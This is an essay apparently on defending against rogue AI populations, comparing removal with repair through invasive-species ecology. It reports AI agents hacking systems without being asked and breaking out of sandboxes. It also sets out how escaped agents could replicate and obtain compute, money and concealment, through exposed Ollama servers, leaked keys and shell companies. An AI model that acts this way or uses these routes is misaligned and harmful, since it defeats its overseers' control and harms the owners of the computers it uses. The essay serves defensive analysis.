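# Removing rogue AI or repairing what it exploits: a comparison of two defence strategies

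## What would it mean to remove a rogue AI, or to repair what it exploits?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and outside their effective control. If such systems escaped and spread across many computers, defenders could find the running copies and shut them down, or they could fix the weaknesses that the systems exploit, such as badly secured computers, fragile infrastructure and institutions that react slowly. Conservationists have faced a similar choice for decades with invasive species, which are animals and plants that spread after people carry them to new places. They can poison the rats on an island or restore the damaged forest that the rats moved into, and the two jobs require different skills and very different amounts of time.

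### Agents, weights and hosts

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns an input into an output such as text or code. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out tasks with many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, defines an agent partly as a system that pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight".

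AI models differ mostly in their weights, a file of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers keep the weights of their best models on their own machines. Others publish theirs, making them open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

Compute is the processing power that a model needs to run, and a host is a computer on which a copy of an AI runs or could run. Not every computer can host every model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports controlled tests of models copying themselves, notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. But many agents avoid this limit because they consist of a small controlling program on one machine that sends requests to a model in a company's data centre, with a secret key that identifies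 the account to charge. A thief who has the key can run agents at the owner's expense without access to the model's weights.

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to get into a computer or do something its owner did not allow. A patch is a change to the program that fixes the flaw. It protects a computer only after someone installs it, so a flaw can remain on thousands of machines long after the maker has written the patch. Some flaws have no patch because the maker does not know about them. Security specialists call these zero-day vulnerabilities, since the maker has had zero days to fix them.

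### Four kinds of rogue activity

People have used the word "rogue" in more than one sense. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, proposed an early definition in 2023. His *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. That definition depends on how much harm the system could do. A definition based on control also covers less harmful cases, and it does not depend on motive. It excludes an AI program that copies itself from machine to machine on a criminal's orders, because the program is doing what the person responsible for it wants. The program becomes rogue AI only if it escapes the criminal's control, although the owners of the infected computers would have to fight it in much the same way in either case.

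The label is also disputed. After a run of incidents in the summer of 2026, Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, urged scepticism about the story that models had "gone rogue". Häggström, in *Going rogue*, called one of those incidents the clearest warning shot so far. It helps to ask exactly what the agents did. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of activity, two that have happened and two that "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

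Breaking in means gaining access to a computer or service without the owner's permission. Human criminals do it every day, which Sourbut estimates costs trillions of dollars a year. AI agents now do it without anyone asking them to. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man whose AI assistant hacked a booking system after he asked it to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a much more serious case from July 2026, in which agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days.

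Breaking out means getting past the limits of a test environment, which developers call a sandbox. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) recounts how agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026. Around the same time, according to Scientific American, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet while trying to complete a cybersecurity challenge. Most of these actions came from one agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. An agent can break out while its model is still running on the operator's own machines, in which case the operator can still switch it off.

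Full escape would take that option away. The agent would be running on outside computers, having either copied its own weights there or set up an open-weight model in its place, and the people who started it could no longer stop it. Nobody has recorded this in the wild. However, models have replicated in controlled tests, and the paper on self-replication cites AI Security Institute figures showing that measured capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations over the same period, but that could change with the next generation of models.

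Infiltration would start inside an organisation that has given an AI system passwords and duties. The system would then use that access against the organisation. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) compares the danger with the older problem of disloyal staff, which organisations still find hard to manage after decades of effort. Sourbut counts this kind as hypothetical as well.

These distinctions matter for defence because they change who can act. If an agent has broken out, its operator may be able to stop it with one command. After a full escape, no single person can shut it down, and defenders would need the cooperation of whoever owns each host. An infiltrator is easy to reach but awkward to remove, because the organisation may by then depend on its work.

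### Removal and repair

Only full escape is likely to produce a rogue AI population that can outlast its operator's decision to stop it. Such a population consists of many running copies of rogue AI. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count an AI system as a member if it is active and can help add further members. Unused weights on a disk do not count, and neither does a hacked computer on which no agent is running. A controlling program and the helpers under it count as a single member if they act as one. The population grows when agents start new copies or recruit AI systems that are already running, and it shrinks when members run out of compute, lose their access, or a defender shuts them down.

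Removal is defence aimed at the rogue agents themselves. A cloud company carries out removal when it finds a copy of an agent running on one of its rented servers, stops the server and deletes the files. An AI developer does the same when it cancels a stolen key, because every agent that depended on the key immediately loses access to its model.

Repair is defence aimed at the weaknesses that agents exploit. Examples include a hospital installing the patch for its remote-access software, and a water company training its staff to run the pumps by hand so that an intruder in the control system cannot cut off the town's water. The weakness can also be human. Sourbut remarks that humans often remain the most vulnerable points in a system, and a company can repair one such weakness by requiring a phone call before any large payment.

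Some measures combine removal and repair. When an administrator replaces a stolen password, the agent that was using it loses its access, which is removal. If the administrator also finds out how the password leaked and closes the leak, that is repair. A rough test for repair is whether the measure would still be worth taking if every rogue agent disappeared. By that test, patching is repair and hunting for servers to shut down is removal.

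### The comparison with invasive species

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) already likened dangerous AI agents to an invasive species, and Crawley and Tanaka borrow the mathematics of animal populations. Applying this ecological comparison to the choice between removal and repair requires more matching terms. The pairings in the table are inferences made for that purpose, and ecologists and security researchers have not agreed on them.

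| Term | On an island | Among computers |
|---|---|---|
| Invader | Rats that arrived by ship | A rogue AI population |
| Habitat | Forest, food, nesting sites | Hosts, compute, stolen keys and money |
| Prior damage | Logging or grazing before the rats came | Missing patches, leaked passwords, understaffed security teams |
| Native community | The birds and plants that lived there before | Legitimate software, its users and the people who look after it |
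| Recovery | Birds breed again, forest regrows | Services work again and people can rely on them |
| Reinvasion | The same or another invader returns after removal | Agents return to machines that someone has cleaned |
| Legacy effect | Soil that stays altered after the invader has gone | A hidden way in that agents left behind, or records they destroyed |

The row on prior damage matters most to the argument. Ecologists distinguish an invader that causes damage, called a driver, from one that profits from damage done by something else, called a passenger. Removal should help a great deal against a driver but rather little against a passenger. If rogue agents resemble passengers, a defender who only deletes copies will have to keep doing so for a long time.

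The comparison also fits worst in this row. An ecologist can often name an earlier state of the island, before the loggers or the rats arrived, and use it as a target. Computer networks have no healthy original state to go back to. A program that agents exploit today may have had its flaw since its release, and last year's version may be worse. An engineer who restores a network from an old backup can restore the vulnerability along with the files. "Damage" is a loose word for these weaknesses, since in many cases nobody inflicted them, and repair often means adding something the network never had.

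Agents can also plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents partly by their ability to plan and to adapt during tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Rats may learn to avoid bait, but they can't learn about an eradication plan in advance. A capable agent could read the announcement of a patch and break into machines before their owners install it, or place spare copies where it expects nobody to look. The animals targeted on islands could do none of this, so success rates there probably overstate how well removal would work against a rogue AI. They may also overstate how well repair would work, because an agent that finds one opening closed can search for another.

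Recruitment has no good parallel either. A rat cannot turn a native bird into a rat, but a rogue population might enlist AI systems that other people were running for ordinary work, and removing those systems would mean a loss for their owners. If the population is built on an open-weight model, defenders also cannot remove the weights, which remain available for download after the last running copy has stopped.

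For these reasons, the comparison can suggest hypotheses about AI but is not evidence for them. The return of rats to an island does not make agents any more likely to return to a server. It does give a reason to check whether they do, and it suggests measuring, for example, how soon agents reappear on cleaned machines and whether they reappear less often if the machines are also patched. Only data on software can answer these questions. Crawley and Tanaka are similarly cautious about their borrowing from ecology, which they describe as a toy theory that does not aim at precise predictions.

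### Ending the population and getting the functions back

"Dealing with" rogue AI can mean eliminating the rogue population or restoring the functions that people value, such as doctors' access to hospital records and the ability to make payments. A defender can achieve either goal without the other.

Suppose that AI agents have spread through a hospital's network and scrambled its records. An engineer could delete every copy of the agents on that network, but the records would still be unreadable. If the hospital instead bought new machines and loaded clean backups onto them, doctors could work again within days, while the same agents kept running in a thousand other networks.

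The two goals also need different measures. The number of running copies measures progress towards ending the population, but it can reach zero while someone still has the weights on a disk and could run them again. Progress on functions is measured by how many services are working and how long they were down. Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to absorb shocks, adapt to them and recover. A society could be very resilient in this sense while the number of agents was still rising.

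The goals sometimes conflict. A cloud company that shuts down a whole data centre to remove a few hundred agents also cuts off every customer hosted there. Repair doesn't always serve both goals either. A patch can help reduce the number of agents by denying them hosts, but it doesn't restore lost files. Hand-operated pumps at a waterworks can keep a town supplied with water without reducing the number of agents.

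## What happened when ecologists removed invasive species?

In many cases, removing an invasive species does not restore the ecosystem, just as a hospital may delete every rogue agent and still be unable to read its records. Workers may clear an invasive plant from a meadow and find years later that the native flowers are as rare as before. Ecologists have measured the effects of removal at hundreds of sites, and the results vary so much that they raise doubts about how much of the damage invasive species cause.

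### Drivers and passengers

In many places where invasive plants dominate, native plants have become scarce. The invaders may have pushed the natives out. But many of these places have also lost habitat to farming or building, which may have thinned out the natives and left room for newcomers that tolerate poor conditions. Both processes produce the same landscape, so Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?* that observation alone could not settle which explanation was right. Much of the evidence against invasive species, they noted, consisted of simple correlations in degraded places.

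Removing an invasive species can, in principle, show whether it is keeping native species scarce. In *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, MacDougall and Turkington (2005) describe two models that predict different results. In the driver model, the invader suppresses native species by competing with them, for example for light, so removing it should let them increase. In the passenger model, native species are scarce for some other reason, such as a change in fire frequency or a shortage of seed, and the invader dominates because that problem affects it less, so removing it should change very little.

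### Two grasses in the Garry oak meadows

MacDougall and Turkington tested the models in Garry oak savanna, a grassland with scattered oaks that grows in southwestern Canada and the northwestern United States. According to Didham and colleagues, only 1–5% of the original habitat remains. Introduced plants make up 55–75% of the species at a typical site and 80–90% of the plant mass. Nature Conservancy of Canada's *Cowichan Garry Oak Preserve* describes how Coast Salish peoples burned the meadows for centuries to encourage camas, a plant with an edible root, and to keep out shrubs and trees. Long-term fire suppression followed. The invaders, the loss of habitat or the lack of fire could therefore explain why native flowers are rare.

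Two introduced grasses, Kentucky bluegrass and orchard grass, made up roughly 50–80% of the plant cover. The researchers mowed the grasses in some plots, weeded them out by the roots in others, and left control plots alone. They applied the treatments for three years, in different seasons and on both deep and shallow soil.

Both treatments let in more light and exposed more bare soil, but soil moisture and nitrogen did not change. Total plant growth fell quickly and stayed low. Cover shifted gradually from grasses to forbs (non-woody flowering plants other than grasses). Most of this shift came from native forbs already growing in the plots, and few new perennials of any origin established themselves. Of the 79 species present, 36 did not respond or declined once the grass cover had gone. The driver model predicted that native plants would regain dominance, but Didham and colleagues concluded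 that they had not.

The researchers then tested whether so few new natives appeared because their seeds could not survive among the grasses or because the seeds were not getting there. They sowed native seed, and some seedlings survived even in the control plots, under heavy grass, although survival was low and improved when the grass was gone. Some native species were therefore short of seed. MacDougall's thesis, *Joint effects of competition, recruitment limitation, and fire suppression* (2004), reports that most of the native species sown established themselves in the grass despite the low light. It plausibly attributes the seed shortage to the loss of more than 95% of the savanna, which has left the remaining fragments isolated and difficult for seeds to reach.

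Forbs and woody plants, which differ most from grasses, responded most strongly to the removal of the two dominant grasses. If the grasses had dominated by taking resources, their removal should have helped similar plants most, because similar plants need the same resources. MacDougall and Turkington took this as a sign that long-term fire suppression mattered more than competition for resources. They judged that the passenger model better explained the grasses' dominance, but added that the grasses still had substantial effects on the other plants.

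Whether the native plants recovered depends a good deal on the measure. In the weeded plots on deep soil, the proportion of native species showed no significant trend over the three years. Yet MacDougall's thesis reports that removal greatly increased the cover of native forbs. *Invasive perennial grasses in Quercus garryana meadows of southwestern British Columbia* (MacDougall 2002) also reports increases in native cover and the total number of species in an earlier experiment near Duncan, British Columbia. These results are compatible if the plants already in the plots spread into the gaps while the missing species did not return. Removal would have fairly satisfied a manager who wanted more flowers from the surviving plants, but bringing back the lost species would have required sowing them, and MacDougall recommended adding such measures.

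### What a failed recovery can prove

Didham and colleagues accepted the general result but did not think it showed the grasses were harmless, because some native plants did benefit from the removal. Common camas, for instance, produced more flowering heads on shallow soil after weeding, so the grasses must have been limiting its growth. They proposed treating the driver and passenger models as extremes of a more general model, in which an invader and habitat disturbance both do harm and their effects may reinforce each other. This model predicts that some native species will recover after a removal and others will not, which is close to what happened.

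Their more serious caveat is that an invader may change a place irreversibly, so that the change persists after the invader is gone. An introduced plant might change how often an area burns, for example, and the new pattern of fire might then keep the natives out by itself. If researchers removed the plant at that point, they would see no recovery and might class it as a passenger, although it had caused the whole problem. A small experiment that starts after the damage cannot rule this out. So if natives fail to return, researchers can conclude that removal is not enough now, but not that the invader was harmless.

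Gurevitch and Padilla, whose work Didham and colleagues cite, noted that native freshwater mussels in the United States were already declining before invasive zebra mussels arrived, after decades of habitat disturbance, overharvesting and pollution. Many ecologists blamed the zebra mussels for the loss, but the invaders might have done far less harm to healthy populations. Looking for a single cause is not very useful in a case like this, because the earlier damage and the invasion each made the other's effects worse.

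Bauer (2012), in *Invasive species*, calls an invader a "back-seat driver" if it needs or benefits from an earlier disruption that is already harming native species, and then adds further harm. A "driver" causes decline directly by bringing something new into the ecosystem, while Bauer regards a "passenger" as a symptom of an underlying problem. An invasive gecko in Hawaii appears to be a back-seat driver. It outcompetes a native gecko for insects, but according to an experiment that Didham and colleagues cite, it does so only where human changes to the habitat have caused the insects to gather in clumps. Removing the invader should help the native gecko there. Changing the habitat so that insects spread out again might also help, although the experiment did not test this.

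A species does not necessarily keep the same role everywhere. *Environmentally‐contingent behaviour of invasive plants as drivers or passengers* reports on an 18-year experiment in a grassland on the northern edge of the Great Plains. The researchers created twelve environments by combining three levels of yearly disturbance with four levels of nitrogen. Of the 19 invasive species present at the start, only two acted as drivers, meaning that they held or increased their dominance and kept the number of other species low. One of them, smooth brome, did so only where disturbance was lower. These results weaken the case for a fixed list of drivers and passengers, and for the idea that invaders always do the most damage on the most disturbed ground.

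### How often does removal lead to recovery?

In *Are ecological systems resilient to invasions?*, Buono, Adams and colleagues (2018) found 163 studies in which people had removed an invasive species and measured the ecological response at least a year later. The response was clearly positive in 51% of the studies, mixed in 18%, and negative or absent in 31%.

The results depended on what the researchers measured. For populations, meaning the numbers of a particular species, 75% of the types of response improved significantly. For communities and ecosystem processes, such as the number of species in a place or the nitrogen in its soil, only 18% did, and the changes were weaker. It makes sense that communities would be harder to restore. A bird population may need only the removal of the animal that eats its eggs, but a plant community needs dozens of species to arrive, survive and reproduce,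 and each may face a different obstacle.

In an earlier version of the review, which covered 151 studies, the group found the same 31% and looked for the conditions that favour recovery. Recovery was more likely in areas with relatively little human disturbance and few other invaders. Animals also recovered more readily than plant communities. Recovery was no more likely after complete eradication than after suppression that removed at least 90% of the invaders, which suggests that the last tenth of the invaders was not usually what held the natives back.

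That last result describes how the rest of the ecosystem responded, not how long the benefit lasts if managers stop work and the surviving invaders multiply. Also, nobody assigned invaders or treatments to sites at random across these studies, so the places where managers attempted full eradication may have differed from the others in ways that also affect recovery. The link with disturbance has the same weakness, although it agrees with what the experiments suggest.

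The group has since enlarged its collection to 185 studies with 1,580 measured responses, followed for between one and 44 years, which Buono and Prior (2022) described in their presentation *From Islands to Invasions and Beyond! Where we will go from here*. They included only cases in which people had removed more than 90% of the invaders and then left the ecosystem to recover without sowing or other restoration, so the set tests removal alone. They predicted, among other things, that larger cleared areas would recover better and that removing one invader from a site with several would backfire more often. They were less sure about isolation, because a remote site is harder for invaders to reach again but also harder for native species to recolonise.

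### Legacy effects and reinvasion

Some removals fail because of legacy effects. Trees can alter the soil and ground litter, and felling them does not undo these changes. In *Beyond Control*, Fuentes-Lillo, García and colleagues (2026) investigated whether removing invasive lodgepole pine from two ecosystems was enough to restore biodiversity and the local climate near the ground. They found that physical conditions improved after removal, but legacy effects still strongly constrained the recovery of biodiversity in both places. They advise managers to follow tree removal with further restoration.

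*Leaving a trace*, a meta-analysis of 46 publications, suggests that legacies are common in some measures and hard to detect in others. Plant cover or biomass was about 29% lower than in the comparison, a log response ratio of −0.34 (the natural logarithm of one average divided by the other). The number of species did not differ significantly.

The loss of cover did not clearly shrink with time. It was about 20% for legacies of under five years and 39% for those of more than five. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that the loss grows, but they don't support simply waiting for it to fade. Results also vary widely between individual studies. One study found altered soil up to ten years after workers cleared an invasive acacia, while another found that the effects of African olive on native Australian legumes did not persist.

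Removing invaders early seems to help. Daniel Tekiela of the University of Wyoming concluded from research on Japanese stiltgrass, an invasive grass, that newly established populations have weaker lasting effects after removal than old ones (Cambridge University Press, *Research Shows the Impact of Invasive Plants Can Linger Long After Eradication*). This gives managers a reason to remove even an invader that has done little harm so far, because removing it may no longer reverse its effects by the time they are obvious.

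Another common problem is reinvasion, which ecologists often call secondary invasion when the newcomer is a different species. *Soil and litter legacy effects of pine invasion* (2025) describes the return of the same species and the arrival of others as risks after pine control in New Zealand, even when the control is intensive, and identifies changes to soil and litter as a possible cause. This connects the two problems, since what the first invader leaves in the ground may affect what grows there next.

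In *Does the type of disturbance matter*, MacDougall and Turkington compared burning with mowing and raking in Garry oak meadows over four years. Burning and mowing worked equally well against the introduced grasses. On shallow soil, however, both were much less effective against introduced species overall, because other introduced plants that had been rare multiplied after the disturbance. Lysgaard later studied removal in another Garry oak ecosystem in *Invasive species removal and changing fire regimes*. The largest change was an increase in other introduced species, and the gains among native species were not statistically significant.

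Removing an invasive species can even make a site worse. Slesak and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of invasive Scotch broom increases its negative effects on soil chemistry*, found that clearing the shrub worsened its effects on the soil and the plant community, and that a secondary invasion followed. The effects were stronger on the poorer of their sites. They saw little evidence of recovery during the study and recommended controlling broom as soon as it establishes, especially on poor land.

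### Where removal has worked well

Removal often works. Half of the studies that Buono and colleagues reviewed had clearly positive outcomes, and some of the best results in conservation come from islands. Many island birds evolved without rats or cats, and a predator that eats their eggs and chicks is one of the clearest examples of a driver in ecology. The sea also slows reinvasion. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, describe eradication as a key tool for restoring islands. *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* reports a total of more than 1,500 successful eradications on over 960 islands.

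In that count, an eradication is successful if the target species is gone. According to the same paper, monitoring after an eradication is still rare and usually covers only a few species. The number of eradications is therefore good evidence that people can clear islands of mammals, but weaker evidence of how completely the islands recover.

*Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* modelled global data on threatened and extinct island vertebrates, and estimated that controlling or eradicating invasive mammals could prevent 41–75% of predicted future local extinctions. Control could halve the risk to highly threatened birds and mammals on small, dry islands, but it might bring little benefit on large, wet ones.

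The broadest evidence for removal comes from *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024), which combined 186 studies containing 665 trials. The trials compared conservation work with what happened or would have happened without it. Conservation improved biodiversity or slowed its decline in about two-thirds of them. Controlling invasive species and problematic native ones had the largest average effect of any type of action, at 7.07 standard deviations. Restoring habitat and reducing its loss had an average effect of 5.58, and protected areas 1.41.

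These figures do not mean that removal would work better than habitat repair at a given site. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly (6.1–8.04 for control and 4.5–6.7 for habitat work), and the trials took place at different sites with different problems. Managers presumably control invaders mostly where they believe invaders are the main threat, which would raise the average for control. The standard of success also differs from the one in the removal reviews. In this analysis, a project can count as positive if native species keep declining but more slowly than they would have without help, which is a real benefit but well short of recovery.

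Langhammer and colleagues also found failures. Herbicide meant for invasive plants in the United States harmed native forbs, and pulling out invasive algae in India caused the algae to spread and establish elsewhere. Removing a top predator can also allow the smaller predators it kept down to multiply. Across all types of conservation, roughly a third of trials had worse results than doing nothing. In about a fifth of all trials, biodiversity declined under the intervention, and in about a ninth it improved by less than it would have without intervention.

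Plants can also respond well to removal. *Multidimensional diversity recovery* describes a three-year field experiment in which removing invasive plants increased the diversity of the remaining community. *Post-Invasion Recovery of Plant Communities Colonised by Gunnera tinctoria* studies a large-leaved invader of grassland. Invaded plots began with an average of 6 plant species, compared with 29 in nearby uninvaded grassland. A year after mechanical removal, cleared plots had 21 species and uncleared plots had 11. By the end of the study, cleared plots had 31 and uninvaded grassland had 36. But an extreme weather event had occurred in the meantime, and uncleared plots had also risen to 25. Removal helped, but the weather seems to have caused much of the increase.

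By contrast, *What Is the Impact of Impatiens parviflora on Diversity and Composition* found no significant difference in the number of native species after researchers removed small balsam from forest plots. Removing a weed is a poor way to bring back native plants if it grows among them without displacing them.

### The conditions for recovery

The evidence indicates that removal works where the invader is the limiting factor, the thing currently preventing native species from increasing, and the site is otherwise sound. A small island where rats eat the eggs of a seabird colony can meet both conditions, because the birds have nest sites and food in the sea, and the rats may be all that keeps their numbers down. The Garry oak meadows met neither condition fully, because the invasive grasses limited only some native species and the meadows lacked both seed and fire.

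The first half of the rule has better support than the second, because field experiments test it directly by removing the invader. The evidence that a sound site matters comes more from comparisons between studies, which differ in many other ways. Still, the comparisons and the experiments agree, and each of the legacy effects found in soil is a physical reason why a damaged site would respond poorly.

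The rule is also hard to apply, because managers often learn whether an invader was the limiting factor only after they have removed it, and a few years may be too short to tell. In the meadows, researchers had to sow seed to find out that the missing flowers could grow there. Further work on such sites has therefore involved more than pulling up grass. At its Cowichan preserve, the Nature Conservancy of Canada has carried out several controlled burns as part of a wider restoration programme. In 2018, one restored section held 600 plants of Howell's triteleia, a rare native wildflower.

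## What does a rogue AI population need, and where would it get it?

The introduced grasses in the Garry oak meadows took over land that earlier changes had made difficult for native plants. Whether a rogue AI population would rely on existing weaknesses in the same way depends on where it gets its resources. If owners secured their machines, agents running on hijacked servers would lose access to them, but an agent that rents a server with its own earnings would be unaffected.

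### Five needs

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, describes autonomous replication as combining the abilities to make money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies, and adapt to new circumstances or security measures. To persist, a population therefore needs a model to run on, compute, money, a network connection and enough concealment to avoid being shut down. It could get each of these through a weakness that someone could repair, or through a channel that also serves lawful customers. This division is an inference from separate studies of attacks, servers and agents.

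| Need | Weaknesses that could supply it | Lawful channels that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or access to a model | Poorly guarded weights, leaked keys, model servers open to anyone | Downloads of open-weight models, paid accounts |
| Compute | Hijacked servers and home computers | Rented servers, free hosting plans, graphics cards from a shop |
| Money | Fraud, stolen cards, cryptocurrency mining on hijacked machines | Paid work, trading, donations |
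| Network access | Hijacked home connections | The connection that comes with any rented server |
| Concealment | Machines that nobody monitors | Resemblance to ordinary web services, companies set up to hold accounts |

A channel counts as lawful here if the seller is doing ordinary business, even if the customer lies. An agent that rents a server under a false name breaks the hosting company's rules, but the service has no flaw for an engineer to patch. A stricter identity check might stop the sale, but it would also burden honest customers somewhat.

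A rogue AI population can also substitute one resource for another. It can buy compute with money, and if it has compute and a downloaded model, it doesn't need an account with an AI company. A stolen key gives it both the model and most of the compute. A defender who cuts off one supply may therefore only push the population towards a more expensive one.

### METR's scenario of 2024

The first detailed account of how a population might meet these needs was *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Researchers already regarded replication as a warning sign. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) mentions an earlier METR model of "autonomous replication and adaptation" and similar ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which AI companies have used in safety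 tests. Those models set out the abilities an AI system would need in order to replicate. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* went on to consider what might happen once agents had those abilities.

In METR's scenario, a capable model gets beyond its developer's control and agents start running on it. They earn money and spend it on compute to run more copies. They spread over hidden clusters of machines to survive attempts to shut them down, and the population may grow large enough to do serious harm. METR argued that having no legal identity would not necessarily stop them from buying compute, because they could act through shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, or buy hardware from ordinary retailers. It also judged that the authorities would find hidden clusters hard to shut down.

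If METR is right about rogue AIs buying compute, patching other people's computers would do little to slow the population's growth. But METR's researchers disagreed about how large the population would become, and the cost of compute is one reason to doubt that it would become large. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, renting hardware in 2026 cost $1–2 an hour for the smaller models in its tests and $5–8 for the largest open-weight one. A copy with the cheaper hardware to itself would have to earn $24–48 a day to stay running. Ten thousand such copies would have to earn roughly $90–175 million a year, in competition with human workers, criminals and the AI agents of lawful companies. Sharing a processor among several agents would lower the cost of each, but a population that funds itself stops growing when another copy would earn less than it costs to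 run. Nobody has measured how large the population would be at that point.

More evidence about ability has accumulated since METR wrote. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that covers obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new compute and persisting there. According to the paper on self-replication, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. RepliBench scored these skills separately, whereas the replication tests of May 2026 combined hacking and copying in a single run.

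The length of the tasks that models can complete is another gauge of how close they are to autonomous replication. In 2025 *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take weeks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it would have reached about 37 hours, close to a working week, by December 2026. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that models are much closer to the threshold.

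Over the same period, two leading developers gave replication less weight in their rules. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so the ability to replicate no longer delays a model's release.

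### Agents that borrow a model

Copying a model means moving a very large file, about 119 gigabytes for the weights of the largest open-weight model in the 2026 tests. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, explains that many agents have much less to move, using the example of OpenClaw, a free framework for running AI agents. Anyone can download the framework, and only a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the weights would take more than a day to send and the text files a fraction of a second.

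The essay gives a harmless example of how such an agent replicates. A user tells her agent to make a copy of itself at a hosting company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, downloads the framework, copies its text files across and starts the new agent. Like the original, the copy uses a model that runs on an AI company's servers, so its own host needs no expensive graphics processors, and a free hosting plan may be enough.

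Finding money would be harder than any of these technical steps. A user may have given the agent a credit card number or left a payment account open in the browser. People have also let agents try to support themselves through prediction markets, odd jobs and new cryptocurrency tokens. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of these experiments fail and some succeed, but warns that it is very difficult to tell results from hype. Humans may also help such agents deliberately. The essay mentions one developer who wants to create and release self-replicating agents.

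By default, such an agent would look to a hosting company like any other small web application that sends requests to a model, and nobody has much reason to investigate it unless it visibly harms someone. But it depends on several companies that could stop it. The AI company can refuse its requests, the hosting company can close its server, and a payment company can block its funds. An agent that runs its own copy of the model's weights needs far more hardware, but it can keep running if an AI company refuses its requests.

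In March 2026 the essay judged that only the most sophisticated models could keep such agents working for long. That gave a few AI companies considerable power to stop them, but that power shrinks as open-weight models improve. An agent could also switch providers, or disguise a suspicious task by splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The essay predicts that this kind of replication will appear sooner than replication with weights and do less damage, and compares it to computer viruses.

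Criminals already write malware that calls a hosted model while it runs, according to *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026). Some attackers get access by subscribing to a model sold on an underground forum, although these models are well below the best commercial ones and suit simple jobs such as writing phishing messages. Attackers also search for leaked keys in material that developers leave behind, and look for private model servers that are open to the internet. The open servers are especially useful to a rogue AI population without money, because they provide a model and the compute to run it without requiring an account or payment.

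### Exposed model servers

Many of these servers are open because of one setting in Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the same machine. Changing the setting makes it reachable from the internet, and it has no built-in password check.

*Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a study by a security company's research group, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were not dependable, and 36% appeared in the scans only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, produced nearly 76% of all observations. About 5,000 of the 175,108 hosts combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%. These smaller counts are a better guide than the total to how much steady compute a rogue AI population could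 find.

Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. An agent needs this because a model that can only write text cannot scan a network or rent a server.

Many of the hosts are also hard to trace. Between 16% and 19%, depending on the method, fitted no category of network, and SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. Even when the type of network is known, the owner may be hard to reach. Consumer and telecom networks were the largest category in one classification, and an address on a home connection leads to an internet provider, which may have no procedure for telling a customer to secure a model server. Website operators tend to trust traffic from such addresses because it appears to come from households, so a hijacked home machine provides some concealment as well as compute.

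The survey is weaker evidence about how many capable agents these hosts could support. The most common models had 8–14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), and smaller ones were almost as common. The smallest model that replicated itself in the 2026 tests had 27 billion. Most of the models on the exposed hosts were also heavily compressed, which lets them run on modest hardware. Many of these machines could run a model that writes spam, but probably few could run an agent that plans and carries out a long series of break-ins.

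An agent with its own weights could install a better model, but only on a machine with enough memory and a suitable graphics processor. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says the main obstacle to replication in the wild is likely finding such machines that are also reachable and have flaws current open-weight models can exploit. This obstacle is shrinking, because the smaller models in the paper's tests already fit within a size limit for high-end consumer graphics cards. That also makes buying hardware from retailers, as METR suggested, more practical than it was in 2024.

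### The hijackings of 2026

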